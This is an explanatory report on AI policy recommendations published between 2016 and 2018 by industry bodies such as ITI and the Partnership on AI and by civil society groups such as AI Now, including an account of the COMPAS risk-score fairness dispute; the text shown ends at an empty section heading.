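# AI policy recommendations by industry bodies and civil society, 2016 to 2018: what they proposed and how they compare

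## What the reports of 2016 to 2018 were and who wrote them

Between September 2016 and December 2018, technology companies, trade unions, human rights groups and university researchers published their first recommendations on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017, and by October 2021 at least 60 countries had some form of AI policy (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*). Most of these organisations and researchers were therefore writing for governments that had not yet decided on an AI policy.

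Most of these texts are principles documents, which set out in general terms how people should develop, use and govern AI. A few are national manifestos, in which a country's research community publicly calls for a national course on AI. Researchers write a manifesto because they want their government to adopt a national strategy, or a better one.

### What "AI" meant in 2016

In these reports, "AI" mostly meant software that scores, classifies or recommends, such as a program that ranks job applicants or estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A present-day reader is more likely to think of chatbots. The US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, used the term "narrow AI" in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for systems that handle one area, such as translation or image recognition. The Council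 judged "general AI" (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) to be at least decades away, and concluded that worries about it "should have little impact on current policy".

Much of narrow AI relied on machine learning. In the older "expert systems", programmers worked with specialists to turn their rules into code. With machine learning, a developer starts with records of past cases, such as login attempts labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, and sets some aside for testing. The developer then picks a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, and defines a measure that rewards a close fit to the records and, usually, a simple rule. Training is the search for parameter values that score well on that measure. The developer then uses the cases set aside to test whether the model also works on data it wasn't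 trained on. Nobody writes the rule down, and a model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, so its developer can look up every number in it and still have no plain explanation of why it works.

Complexity of this kind is one reason to call a system a black box, but the critics who used the phrase most pointedly were worried about a lack of outside scrutiny. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), from the AI Now research institute at New York University, applied it to systems that public agencies use without review or validation, whether they license them from a vendor or build them themselves. In the policy dispute, a black-box system is one whose workings or test results are closed to the people it affects and to outside reviewers. Even a ten-line formula qualifies if the vendor keeps it secret. A disclosure rule can make such a formula available for review,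 but it cannot make a hundred million parameters understandable.

Definitions of AI also varied. The Information Technology Industry Council (2018), or ITI, described AI as "a suite of technologies" that can learn, reason, adapt and perform tasks in ways inspired by the human mind. Campolo and colleagues used a broader definition, which ranged from "early rule-based algorithmic systems" to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. A fixed table of points that a welfare office runs on a computer would probably count as AI under Campolo and colleagues' definition but not under ITI's. Two authors could therefore both call for rules on "AI" and mean quite different systems.

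### What prompted the writing

Much of the American activity goes back to the Obama White House. Between May and July 2016, its Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops with universities and other partners, on subjects from law and governance to technical safety. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also invited written comments and received 161. The Council published its report on 12 October.

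The workshops also led to lasting institutions. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker co-chaired the first AI Now symposium in July 2016 in collaboration with the White House, and the AI Now reports grew out of it. Terah Lyons, executive secretary of the subcommittee that developed the Council's report, was by 2018 running the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded. The people involved formed a fairly small circle, which probably explains some of the documents' shared vocabulary.

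Public cases of biased scoring made the discussion urgent. In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published evidence that a commercial tool used by some US judges produced racially biased risk scores, though the vendor disputed this. Workshop participants often cited the case. The National Science and Technology Council added the example of a photo-captioning program that labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". In testing, its developers had found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos, but they had not looked closely at how it labelled human faces.

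A system can be biased in this way even if its developer is not, which the Council illustrated with an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to tell real names from false ones. Invented names tend to be fanciful, so the model may learn that a first name which appears only once in the data is probably false. That rule works across the whole population, but if a small ethnic minority has its own first names, they will often appear only once, and the model will flag real people as fakes. Because the problem comes from the group's size, it can occur even when the data is perfectly representative and nobody has treated the group differently. If the example is right, a company's good intentions are weak evidence that its system is fair, and someone has to test the system on the groups concerned.

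In December 2016 the White House published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which covered AI's effects on work. The report acknowledged great uncertainty about these effects. AI might have no large new effect on employment, or the economy might suffer a bigger shock than in recent decades. The report expected some occupations, such as drivers and cashiers, to face displacement or restructuring at a minimum. It proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for the jobs of the future, and helping workers in the transition, including through measures to "empower workers".

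In Europe the main legal event was the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and which applied from May 2018. Its provisions included a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation governs personal data, not AI as such, but it covered much of the scoring that these reports raised concerns about.

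### Why there were few rules for AI itself

Officials in Washington mostly thought they did not need new rules for AI. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the people who answered the White House's request for comments broadly agreed that sweeping rules would be a mistake for the time being. They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead. Vehicle safety regulation, for instance, could evolve to cover self-driving cars without a new structure. The Council similarly said that when a risk is already regulated, policymakers should first ask whether the existing rules deal with it. It added that agencies would need their own technical experts to do this well.

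That reasoning is strongest for cars and aircraft, which have had safety regulators for decades. It is much weaker for risk scores in bail hearings, because no federal agency was responsible for testing these scores before judges relied on them. Many of the civil society recommendations concern this second kind of case.

European institutions were more willing to legislate but had not yet produced any laws specific to AI. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics (European Parliament, 2017). In October 2017 the heads of government, meeting as the European Council, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. AI Now and ITI both published that month.

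### Who the authors were

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association, which represents the companies of an industry and is funded by them. It dates from 1916, according to its submission to the Brazilian Senate, *Considerações do ITI sobre Inteligência Artificial e Recomendações de Políticas Públicas* (2022). Its members in 2017 included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Flood (2017) described it as a lobbying group and listed IBM among its funders in *Washington told ‘No AI regulation’ by big IT vendors*. ITI is open about this role and calls itself the industry's "premier advocate".

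Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as advocacy groups, unions and independent research institutes. It includes UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, and the human rights groups Amnesty International and Access Now. It also includes AI Now, though AI Now had ties to industry. Whittaker and Crawford helped to write its 2017 report, which contains some of the sharpest criticism of the industry, and the title page lists Google Open Research among Whittaker's affiliations and Microsoft Research among Crawford's.

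The Partnership on AI fits neither category neatly. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched it as a non-profit on 28 September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, presented it as a forum for open discussion that would also formulate best practices. Its director, Lyons (2018), told Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* that companies and non-profits had equal representation on the board, and that the Partnership was "supported and shaped by" its partners and was "not a lobbying organization". All five founding companies also appear in the lists of ITI's members or funders. Because ITI exists to lobby, it is the better source on what the companies hoped for from governments.

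The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out its members' commitments in eight parts. Members undertake to seek benefits for as many people as possible, to listen to the public, to support open research on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI, and to keep that research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. They also promise business a voice and aim for a culture of trust among scientists and engineers. The longest tenet covers privacy and security, respect for everyone whom AI may affect, social responsibility among researchers, and robust and reliable technology. It also contains the firmest commitment, to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Another tenet is that people should be able to understand and interpret AI systems, "for purposes of explaining the technology". That purpose is modest, because the tenets do not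 promise an explanation to a person who wants to contest the loss of a benefit or a job.

### The documents in order of date

- 28 September 2016: the Partnership on AI is founded, on the basis of its eight tenets.
- January 2017: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issues the Asilomar principles, which look further ahead than most to highly capable AI.
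- March 2017: researchers draft the Barcelona Declaration on the proper development and use of AI in Europe.
- 18 October 2017: AI Now publishes its second annual report, with ten recommendations.
- 24 October 2017: ITI releases its AI Policy Principles.
- December 2017: UNI Global Union publishes ten principles for ethical AI.
- May 2018: Amnesty International and Access Now launch the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning.
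- September 2018: Dutch AI researchers publish their national manifesto.
- October 2018: the Public Voice, a coalition of privacy and consumer advocates, issues the Universal Guidelines for AI.
- December 2018: a group at the Université de Montréal publishes the Montreal Declaration after a public consultation.

Sources disagree on two of these dates. Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems researcher who compared 22 such texts, dates the Partnership's tenets to April 2018. Lyons attached them to her testimony that month and described them as part of the basis on which the organisation had formed. Clarke also dates the union principles to December 2017, but the web page for UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is stamped 11.02.17.

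The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) issued its "Global AI Policy Recommendations" in March 2021, after the period covered here. They belong with these reports because they succeed the 2017 principles and show where the industry's position went once governments had begun to draft laws. In a letter of September 2021, *ITI Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Request* (2021), ITI wrote that it had issued the recommendations "earlier this year", and the file name in the link contains the date 23 March 2021.

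### Whom they addressed, and whether they bind anyone

ITI divided its 2017 principles among the technology industry, governments and partnerships between the two. Campolo and colleagues addressed public agencies first, then companies and the research field. UNI wrote for unions, shop stewards and workers, but also wanted AI designers and managers to take notice. *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* was meant as a code of conduct for researchers and developers. The Dutch researchers addressed their own government and the bodies that fund research, so they had a direct interest in the response. Most of the other groups also had a direct interest in what they proposed, since companies would benefit from lighter rules and unions from more bargaining power.

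None of these texts has legal force. Those from industry are self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and enforce themselves. ITI called its principles a "promise" to design AI responsibly, and the Partnership's members "endeavor to uphold" their tenets, which name no penalty for a member that fails to. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, objected that there are "no teeth" if a company breaks rank, in remarks that Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017) reprinted. AI Now's recommendations bind nobody either, but they called for outside oversight, which an agency or a legislature could impose. The unions had another route, since a demand that an employer accepts in a collective agreement is enforceable as a contract in many countries. The Toronto Declaration appealed to human rights treaties that already bind the states that have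 ratified them.

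## The industry position in the ITI recommendations

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents makers of chips, computers and network equipment as well as software and internet companies, many more than the five companies that founded the Partnership on AI. It had 80 members by June 2022, it told the Brazilian Senate. Member companies worked on the AI Policy Principles for a year before ITI released them in October 2017, Associations Now reported. IBM, Microsoft, AMD and NCR issued statements with the release, according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide*. The principles are only five pages long, according to 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. Texts that competitors have to agree on tend to include only what none of them objects to, which probably explains some of the vaguer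 passages.

### What the companies took on themselves

ITI's members accepted a responsibility to build principles into the design of AI "beyond compliance with existing laws" and to guard against misuse they could reasonably predict. Highly autonomous systems had to respect international conventions protecting human dignity, rights and freedoms. The members also committed to safe design and to safeguards that keep people in control of a system, according to Digital Watch's *Tech industry groups adopts AI policy principles*. Inside Privacy noted that ITI also stressed high security standards, so that the public would stay willing to share sensitive data.

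ITI also wanted "robust and representative" data, meaning roughly that the training data should resemble the people on whom a system will later be used. This addresses one cause of bias, but not the one in Moritz Hardt's example of rare first names, where a model fails a small minority even though the data is perfectly representative.

The wording is softer on the most disputed subjects. The companies promised to act themselves on safety, but on bias and inequity they promised to work with others to reduce the harm, and on accountability they promised to help "inform" a "reasonable" framework. For example, if an autonomous system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person might have a claim against the developer, the bank or the supplier of the data. ITI did not propose who should be liable but offered to help decide, which commits a company to much less than accepting liability would.

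### What they asked of governments

ITI asked governments to provide funding and incentives for "long-term, high-risk" research on subjects ranging from cyber-defence and fraud detection to robotics and human augmentation. Companies tend to underfund such research because the returns are distant and rivals can share in them. ITI supported its request with projections that AI would create more than $60 billion of value a year in the United States by 2020, and between $7 trillion and $13 trillion worldwide by 2025. The upper worldwide estimate is nearly twice the lower one, so the projections show little more than that ITI expected AI to create a great deal of value.

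ITI asked governments to look at their existing policy tools and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes". It argued that applications of AI vary too widely for a single approach to fit them all, and that too much regulation could reduce the number of products on the market, particularly those from startups and smaller businesses. ITI accepted that some sectors might need their own approaches and offered to work with regulators on "legitimate concerns where they occur".

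This position leaves room for some regulation but puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule. The argument about startups has some merit, because a small company spreads the fixed cost of compliance over fewer sales. But it is a slightly odd argument for ITI to lead with, since many of its best-known members were among the largest companies in the world and could have afforded to comply.

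ITI's most specific request concerned trade secrets. According to Altiorem's *AI policy principles*, ITI asked governments not to make companies hand over technology, source code, algorithms or encryption keys as a condition of doing business. Source code is the program text that programmers write, and an encryption key is the secret value that unlocks protected data. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, ITI warned that failing to protect such property "could present a significant cyber risk". It also wanted governments to protect intellectual property in AI through trade agreements, which are harder to amend than ordinary laws.

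ITI's wording covers demands for access made for very different reasons. A foreign government might demand a company's code before letting it into the market, and the company has reason to fear that the code might end up with a local competitor. A regulator might also ask to see the algorithm in a hiring program to check it for bias before it goes on sale.

### Partnerships, access and jobs

In its section on public-private partnerships, ITI conceded that existing gaps in wages, income and wealth could widen if the value from AI "favors only certain incumbent entities". Several of its own members were such incumbents. ITI proposed broadening access to computing resources, education and training, and letting more people take part in developing the technology. These measures would help new developers start, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the market power of a company that already has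 the customers and the data.

ITI believed that most emerging AI systems perform a specific task and assist employees without replacing them. It still expected workers to need help with job changes and losses, and wanted industry, universities and governments to provide training together. The training would cover science and engineering, but also the humanities and social sciences, because developers need to understand human behaviour. ITI suggested that AI tools could help people plan their careers and change jobs.

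### The requests of October 2018

A year later the US government invited comments on an update to its 2016 research plan for AI. ITI's *Comment on the Request for Information* (2018) repeats the 2017 sentence on new laws almost word for word, but it is far more concrete on privacy, data and standards.

ITI recommended a national privacy law, consistent with a framework it had published that month. The United States had a patchwork of privacy rules, and ITI feared that more states would follow California in passing their own and that conflicts between these laws could have a "chilling effect" on AI. ITI's caution about legislation evidently depended on what the legislation would do, since it supported a law that would spare its members from following a different one in each state.

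ITI also wanted free access to government datasets in a form suitable for machine learning, as long as privacy and security were protected. It pointed to France, whose national strategy included opening public data for public-interest uses such as health. More unusually, it proposed letting Americans opt in to data collection through services they already use, such as Social Security, Medicare and tax payments. ITI said consent should be "meaningful" but did not explain how an agency would ensure this, which is hard to guarantee when people depend on the service.

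ITI's requests on standards matter most for the later argument about regulation. A technical standard is a shared written specification, for example of how to test a system or what to document. ITI wanted international bodies to write AI standards by consensus, with industry leading and governments taking part. Companies would then adopt the standards voluntarily and rely on "self-attestation", in which a company itself declares that its product meets the standard. ITI accepted that governments might need some mandatory requirements, for example for public safety, but wanted as few as possible.

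Self-attestation is cheap and quick, and it works reasonably well when customers can easily detect a false declaration. Bias in a scoring system is harder to detect, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and not the pattern. The method can also fail when the company is honest. The developers of the photo-captioning program that mislabelled dark-skinned faces had tested it and found it accurate on most photos, so they could have attested to its quality in good faith.

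In an appendix, ITI wrote that standards should not create trade barriers, serve the industries of a single nation or impose one nation's culture or ethics. It also wrote that standards should not replace making or updating national laws on AI, which is a concession from an association that preferred voluntary rules. Finally, it wrote that standards should not "limit the pace of AI innovation". Taken literally, this would rule out any standard that requires a long safety test before release, though ITI presumably meant only needless delay.

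### What changed in March 2021

The Global AI Policy Recommendations of March 2021 cover five areas, which NIGP (2023), an American association for public procurement, listed in a summary:

- **Innovation.** ITI called for a skilled AI workforce, investment in research and development, and use of the data that is already available.
- **Public understanding.** Trust in AI is a responsibility that developers, the wider industry and policymakers share, as ITI (2022) later recalled in its principles on transparency. It had encouraged governments to promote "meaningfully explainable" systems, so that people can hold someone accountable for a decision.
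- **Security.** ITI stressed cybersecurity and the protection of privacy.
- **Regulation.** Governments should regulate AI to address specific harms, agree on common parameters and take a risk-based approach.
- **Global engagement.** Governments should work together internationally.

Most of the recommendations continue ITI's 2017 principles, but on regulation ITI moved from warning governments about new rules to describing the kind of rules they should make. Under a risk-based approach, legal requirements increase with the harm that a use of AI could do. A program that recommends films would face few or no duties, while one that screens job applicants would face several.

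ITI had already written in 2017 that AI solutions must fit the risks of the particular context in which a system operates, according to Altiorem's summary of its principles. At that time ITI listed this among the industry's own responsibilities, as guidance for companies, but by 2021 it had accepted the same test as a basis for law.

How much a company gives up by accepting risk-based regulation depends on which uses count as high-risk and who decides. ITI later defined an application as high-risk when a bad outcome could have a significant impact on people, especially by discriminating against them or affecting their health, safety, freedom or human rights. This fairly broad definition would cover risk scores in bail hearings, hiring programs and decisions on welfare benefits.

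ITI conceded less on who decides. In its 2022 submission to Brazil, the Information Technology Industry Council proposed wording for a binding duty, similar to one in Brazil's data protection law, that would require organisations to adopt suitable measures against risk and keep them up to date. It also argued that organisations are best placed to assess their own risks, choose their safeguards and verify that the safeguards work. This brings back the self-attestation of 2018 within a legal framework, because the company would be the main judge of whether it had met its legal duty.

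DIGITALEUROPE (2019), the European trade association for digital technology, had called for a risk-based approach sixteen months before ITI did. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, a month after ITI's recommendations appeared. The companies had probably concluded that Europe would legislate anyway, and that a law confined to risky uses was the mildest they could expect. The only evidence for this is the timing, though, and ITI's stated reason was that trust in AI requires governments to address its problems as well as support it.

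### The case for ITI's position

The best argument for delaying regulation in 2017 was that nobody yet knew what good rules would be. Even Patrick Lin, an ethicist who criticised ITI's principles, told Gizmodo that a government which regulates too early may be "betting on the wrong standards". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected regulation to become necessary eventually but wanted more research first. He thought the people calling for rules struggled to say exactly what needed regulating and how to enforce it.

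ITI (2021) developed this argument in its letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency then preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST could draw on decades of practice when it wrote its earlier cybersecurity framework, but there was no comparable experience with AI. There was no real consensus on what fairness means for an AI system or what a company can reasonably do to reduce bias. A law that simply required AI systems to be fair would have left courts and regulators to settle questions that were still open among researchers.

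The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) warned that technical definitions age badly, and its own drafting supports that warning. The European Commission's proposed definition of AI covered software that generates "content, predictions, recommendations or decisions". In June 2022, ITI told Brazil that it had suggested different wording to the EU, closer to a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). ITI's wording kept predictions, recommendations and decisions but dropped content. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is designed to generate content, so the Commission's wording lasted better than ITI's.

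ITI and its allies also argued that existing law already covered AI, because privacy, consumer protection and product safety rules apply to a product whether or not it contains AI. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to the EU's directives on product liability and machinery, which in its view had worked well with new technologies and still did. Like the National Science and Technology Council in 2016, it wanted lawmakers to look for gaps in existing law before they wrote new rules. This is a sensible procedure, but a law that applies may still be impossible to use in practice. For example, a person who suspects that a secret score discriminated against them may have a good legal claim but no way to collect the evidence.

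In its letter to NIST, ITI compared a system that malfunctions and injures someone in a factory with one that refuses a mortgage because of an applicant's attributes. These harms need different safeguards, and the risk can differ greatly even when the underlying algorithm is the same. In another letter to the agency, ITI (2022) added systems that don't deal with people at all, such as one that analyses weather readings and passes the results to another machine. Privacy checks on such a system would cost money and protect nobody. These examples are a strong objection to a uniform rule for AI but not to strict rules for hiring or lending, which may be why they led ITI to support risk-based regulation rather than oppose regulation altogether.

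Finally, conflicting national rules are expensive, because a company that sells one product in thirty countries might have to test and document it under several incompatible systems. ITI worried that the EU proposal seemed to rely exclusively on European standards as proof of compliance, and it asked the EU to use international ones. In *Multi Association Recommendations for the G20*, ITI, DIGITALEUROPE and other trade associations asked the G20 in 2021 to let companies use international standards to show that they meet new legal requirements. ITI has kept this position, and joined other associations in a call for global collaboration on AI (TECH7, 2025). The cost is real, but strict rules would avoid it as well as lenient ones if every country shared them.

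These arguments also reflect a disagreement about what to do when nobody can measure a risk. ITI wrote that a lack of measurements does not make a system high-risk, and that missing data should not justify halting all use of a technology. This is logically correct, but missing data doesn't make a system safe either. If the system stays in use while researchers work on better measurements, the people it scores bear the risk, usually without having a say.

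### The criticism in 2017 and ITI's assurances

Much of the press read the principles as a lobby's request not to be regulated. Flood put it that way in his headline, which overstates what ITI wrote. Gizmodo called the principles "self-serving" and an attempt to delay inevitable rules. That may well be right about the motive, but the arguments could still be sound, since a company can have a selfish reason to make a true claim.

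Lin also argued that self-regulation means "letting the fox guard the henhouse" and may leave the public with even less information than a government regulator would provide. He saw a tension in the industry telling people both that AI would change everything and that they needn't worry because the companies had it under control. His strongest objection was that a law applies to everyone, while no association could get every AI developer to follow its rules. The industry included many startups and even individuals working from their basements. This problem would remain even if every ITI member kept its promises. It also weakens ITI's case for sparing startups from regulation, because ITI's own principles couldn't reach those small developers.

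Gizmodo also objected that ITI had asked for public research money without listing AI safety funding among its principles. ITI partly addressed this in its 2018 submission by asking the government to invest more in research on the accountability, safety, fairness and privacy of AI systems, but it did not propose a matching sum from its members.

When ITI released the principles, its president, Dean Garfield, promised that "human safety will be at the center" as companies develop AI, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Tech Trade Group Issues Policy Principles to Promote Responsible AI R&D, Deployment*. He said the principles would evolve with the technology and that ITI looked forward to working with lawmakers, academics and the public. These assurances of good intentions don't answer Lin's objections about enforcement and coverage. Garfield did not say what would happen to a member that broke the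 principles, or how an outsider would find out.

### What was common to industry and what was ITI's own

In October 2017 Intel, an ITI member, published a white paper on AI policy in which it agreed with ITI on many points (Intel, 2017). Intel asked for public research money, open government data and retraining. It also wanted governments to remove unwarranted rules that force companies to keep data within a country.

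On oversight, however, Intel was more willing than ITI to accept outside control. It wrote that "oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI", and it asked for robust privacy laws. It also endorsed a set of accountability principles, originally written for privacy, that include external verification and external enforcement, which are close to what Lin found missing from ITI's text. Intel also admitted that it may be impossible to work out how some algorithms produced a particular result. Intel may have differed from ITI because it mainly sold chips, so close scrutiny of a hiring or lending program would have fallen on its customers. Its position suggests that a large technology company could support both research spending and oversight by regulators.

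Intel was also blunter than ITI about jobs. ITI emphasised that AI assists employees, while Intel expected automation across broad categories of work, including truck and taxi driving. Intel wanted governments to retrain people and also to promote human employment directly, for example through incentives in publicly funded infrastructure projects.

Like ITI, DIGITALEUROPE disliked uniform rules and wanted to protect code. It argued that meaningful transparency means giving general information about the data or the main parameters of an algorithm, not revealing the code itself. But it also named trade unions among the groups that should discuss AI's effects on skills and work. Only ITI appears to have warned against new taxes and favored self-attestation.

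## The AI Now 2017 report and its case for public accountability

Six days before ITI released its AI Policy Principles, Campolo and colleagues asked public agencies, including courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices, to stop using AI systems that no outsider had checked. Both groups knew that there were no settled methods for testing AI for bias. ITI later gave this as a reason for lawmakers to wait, whereas the AI Now authors thought agencies should hold off on using the systems until they had been checked.

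### How the authors made the report

The work began with a symposium at the MIT Media Lab, which Wright (2017) announced in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*. According to the AI Now Institute's *2017 symposium*, more than 100 experts from industry, universities, civil society and government spent the day in closed discussions, then attended a free public event that evening. Vecchione (2017) recalled in *AINow Symposium Recap* that each guest had to come with a view on what the field most needed to address in the next twelve months.

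The AI Now 2017 Report reviews the previous year's research on work, bias, civil rights and ethics. Its 191 footnotes cite law reviews, computer science papers and a good deal of journalism. It doesn't explain how its sources were chosen, so the review may lean towards studies that found problems. The experts' discussions informed the ten recommendations, but AI Now presented the recommendations as its own views.

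Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo worked at New York University. Of the two senior authors, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and Whittaker had founded Open Research at Google, according to Gershgorn's *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code* (2017). The university celebrated the launch of AI Now as an institute on 15 November, a month after the report, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*.

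These jobs gave the authors inside knowledge but may also have given them a reason to soften their criticism of their employers. They did criticise Google for job advertisements that reached men and women unequally, and for the way its subsidiary DeepMind acquired patient data from Britain's National Health Service. But they made their strictest demand of public agencies, and asked companies mainly to test their products and publish the results. The legal argument for starting with the state is enough to explain this difference, without any pressure from an employer.

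### What the ten recommendations ask for

The first recommendation is that public agencies responsible for "high stakes" domains, such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should no longer use black-box systems. This includes unreviewed models trained by others.

The second and third recommendations are for companies. Before release, a company should run rigorous trials to make sure the system won't amplify biases and errors. It should publish the methods and results, with version numbers so readers can tell which release a result applies to. After release, it should keep monitoring the system in different settings and communities, because laboratory tests can't catch every problem. In high-stakes uses, it should prioritise the experience of marginalised groups.

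The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a post that accompanied the report, compared testing AI systems to testing new drugs, which go through trials before sale and monitoring afterwards. The comparison is useful but leaves out the regulator. A drug maker also runs its own trials, but it can't sell the drug until a regulator has accepted the results. AI Now proposed no such regulator in 2017, so a company could have published poor results and released its product anyway.

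Still, AI Now asked for more than the self-attestation that ITI proposed a year later. The company does the testing under both schemes, but AI Now's scheme also lets outsiders read how the company tested and find what it missed. The developers of the photo-captioning program that mislabelled dark-skinned faces would have had to publish their figures, and a reader could have asked why there were none for faces.

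The post also noted that a company selling a multipurpose component, such as face recognition or emotion detection, can't foresee every product that will contain it. The post suggested that the company could license such a component only for approved uses whose risks someone had considered.

Four recommendations concern research and standards:

- Researchers and policymakers should study how employers use AI to hire, monitor and manage people, and not only how many jobs it replaces.
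- The field should develop standards for recording where training data came from and how people have used it since. OpenAI, for example, had trained a model on a year of messages from the forum Reddit, whose users are hardly typical of everyone who speaks English.
- Work on bias should draw on law, medicine and the social sciences, since a purely technical approach may optimise a system without anyone knowing what it ought to optimise.
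- The field urgently needs standards for auditing systems in actual use.

Two more recommendations concern the people who build AI. Companies, universities and conferences should publish figures on the participation of women and minorities, and the industry should hire experts from other disciplines and give them power over decisions. Campolo and colleagues reported that women made up about 18 percent of US computer science graduates but only 11 percent of computer engineers. African Americans and Hispanics held 11 percent of technology jobs and made up 27 percent of the population. These figures describe computing in general, and Campolo and colleagues also criticized the lack of comparable ones for AI. Their examples, such as speech recognition that worked poorly for women, make it plausible that a more diverse team builds a fairer system, but the figures don't establish it.

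The tenth recommendation is that ethical codes need strong oversight and accountability mechanisms, because nobody was tracking whether companies followed them.

### A ban or a condition

The first recommendation in the AI Now 2017 Report is that agencies "should no longer use" black-box systems, which reads as a ban. But the report adds that such systems should "at a minimum" be available for public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards. This reads as a condition that an agency could meet while keeping the system.

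The press mostly described AI Now's recommendation as a ban. Sample (2017), in *Computer Says No*, reported in the Guardian that AI Now wanted agencies to ban black-box AI because nobody could explain its decisions. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* instead described a phase-out until people understand the systems better, aimed mainly at deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

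The authors' wording better supports reading the recommendation as a condition on use. They defined the problem as "unreviewed or unvalidated use", which no longer describes a system that has passed a review. Crawford told Sample that high-stakes systems must be "accountable to the public", and an agency can make a system accountable without understanding every parameter. In their post, the authors also welcomed a bill before the New York City Council that would require transparency and testing. Their main examples, a risk score and teacher ratings, used fairly conventional statistics rather than deep learning, and outsiders couldn't examine them because the vendors kept the details secret.

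The choice between banning unexplainable systems and requiring that systems be available for auditing matters most for a neural network that performs well in public tests but that nobody can explain. A hospital would have to give up such a network under a ban, but could keep it under the auditing requirement. However, a system can be available for auditing for years without anyone auditing it. The AI Now 2017 Report didn't specify who should do the auditing, what result would count as a failure, or who could then order an agency to stop using the system.

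### What the COMPAS dispute showed

Campolo and colleagues' best-known evidence was COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica had reported on in May 2016. They gave it one sentence, calling it racially biased. The dispute over whether it was biased is more complicated than that, and it bears directly on what a public audit could achieve.

Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 with its own analysis of the same data. The main figures, rounded, are these:

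| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been labelled lower-risk. Northpointe relied on the last row. A higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

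Both calculations were correct. Later in 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a risk score can't satisfy both kinds of fairness at once, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for the measures in this dispute. Her version comes down to one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

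Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get the higher-risk label, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who don't.

Suppose a score flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend in each of two groups, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second group, 300 of 1,000 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or 17 percent. People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group, even though nobody has treated the groups differently.

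COMPAS could therefore have passed or failed an audit, depending on which measure the auditor chose. Campolo and colleagues didn't mention Northpointe's reply, but they cited Kleinberg's proof and similar work by the criminologist Richard Berk, and concluded that the choice involves "important value judgments about how society should work". This is the best argument for their sixth recommendation, on going beyond technical fixes. It also exposes a gap in their first, because "accountability standards" mean little until somebody has chosen the measure.

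The data is also flawed, because new charges record what the police found, which isn't the same as what people did. Campolo and colleagues cited a study by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group of what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. The study found that PredPol would have sent more officers to neighbourhoods of colour. Officers who patrol a district more heavily record more offences there, and if those records go back into the program, it sends still more officers. Scores that courts already use are also hard to check. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has no chance to reoffend, so nobody learns whether the high score was right.

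### The pneumonia model and two weaker examples

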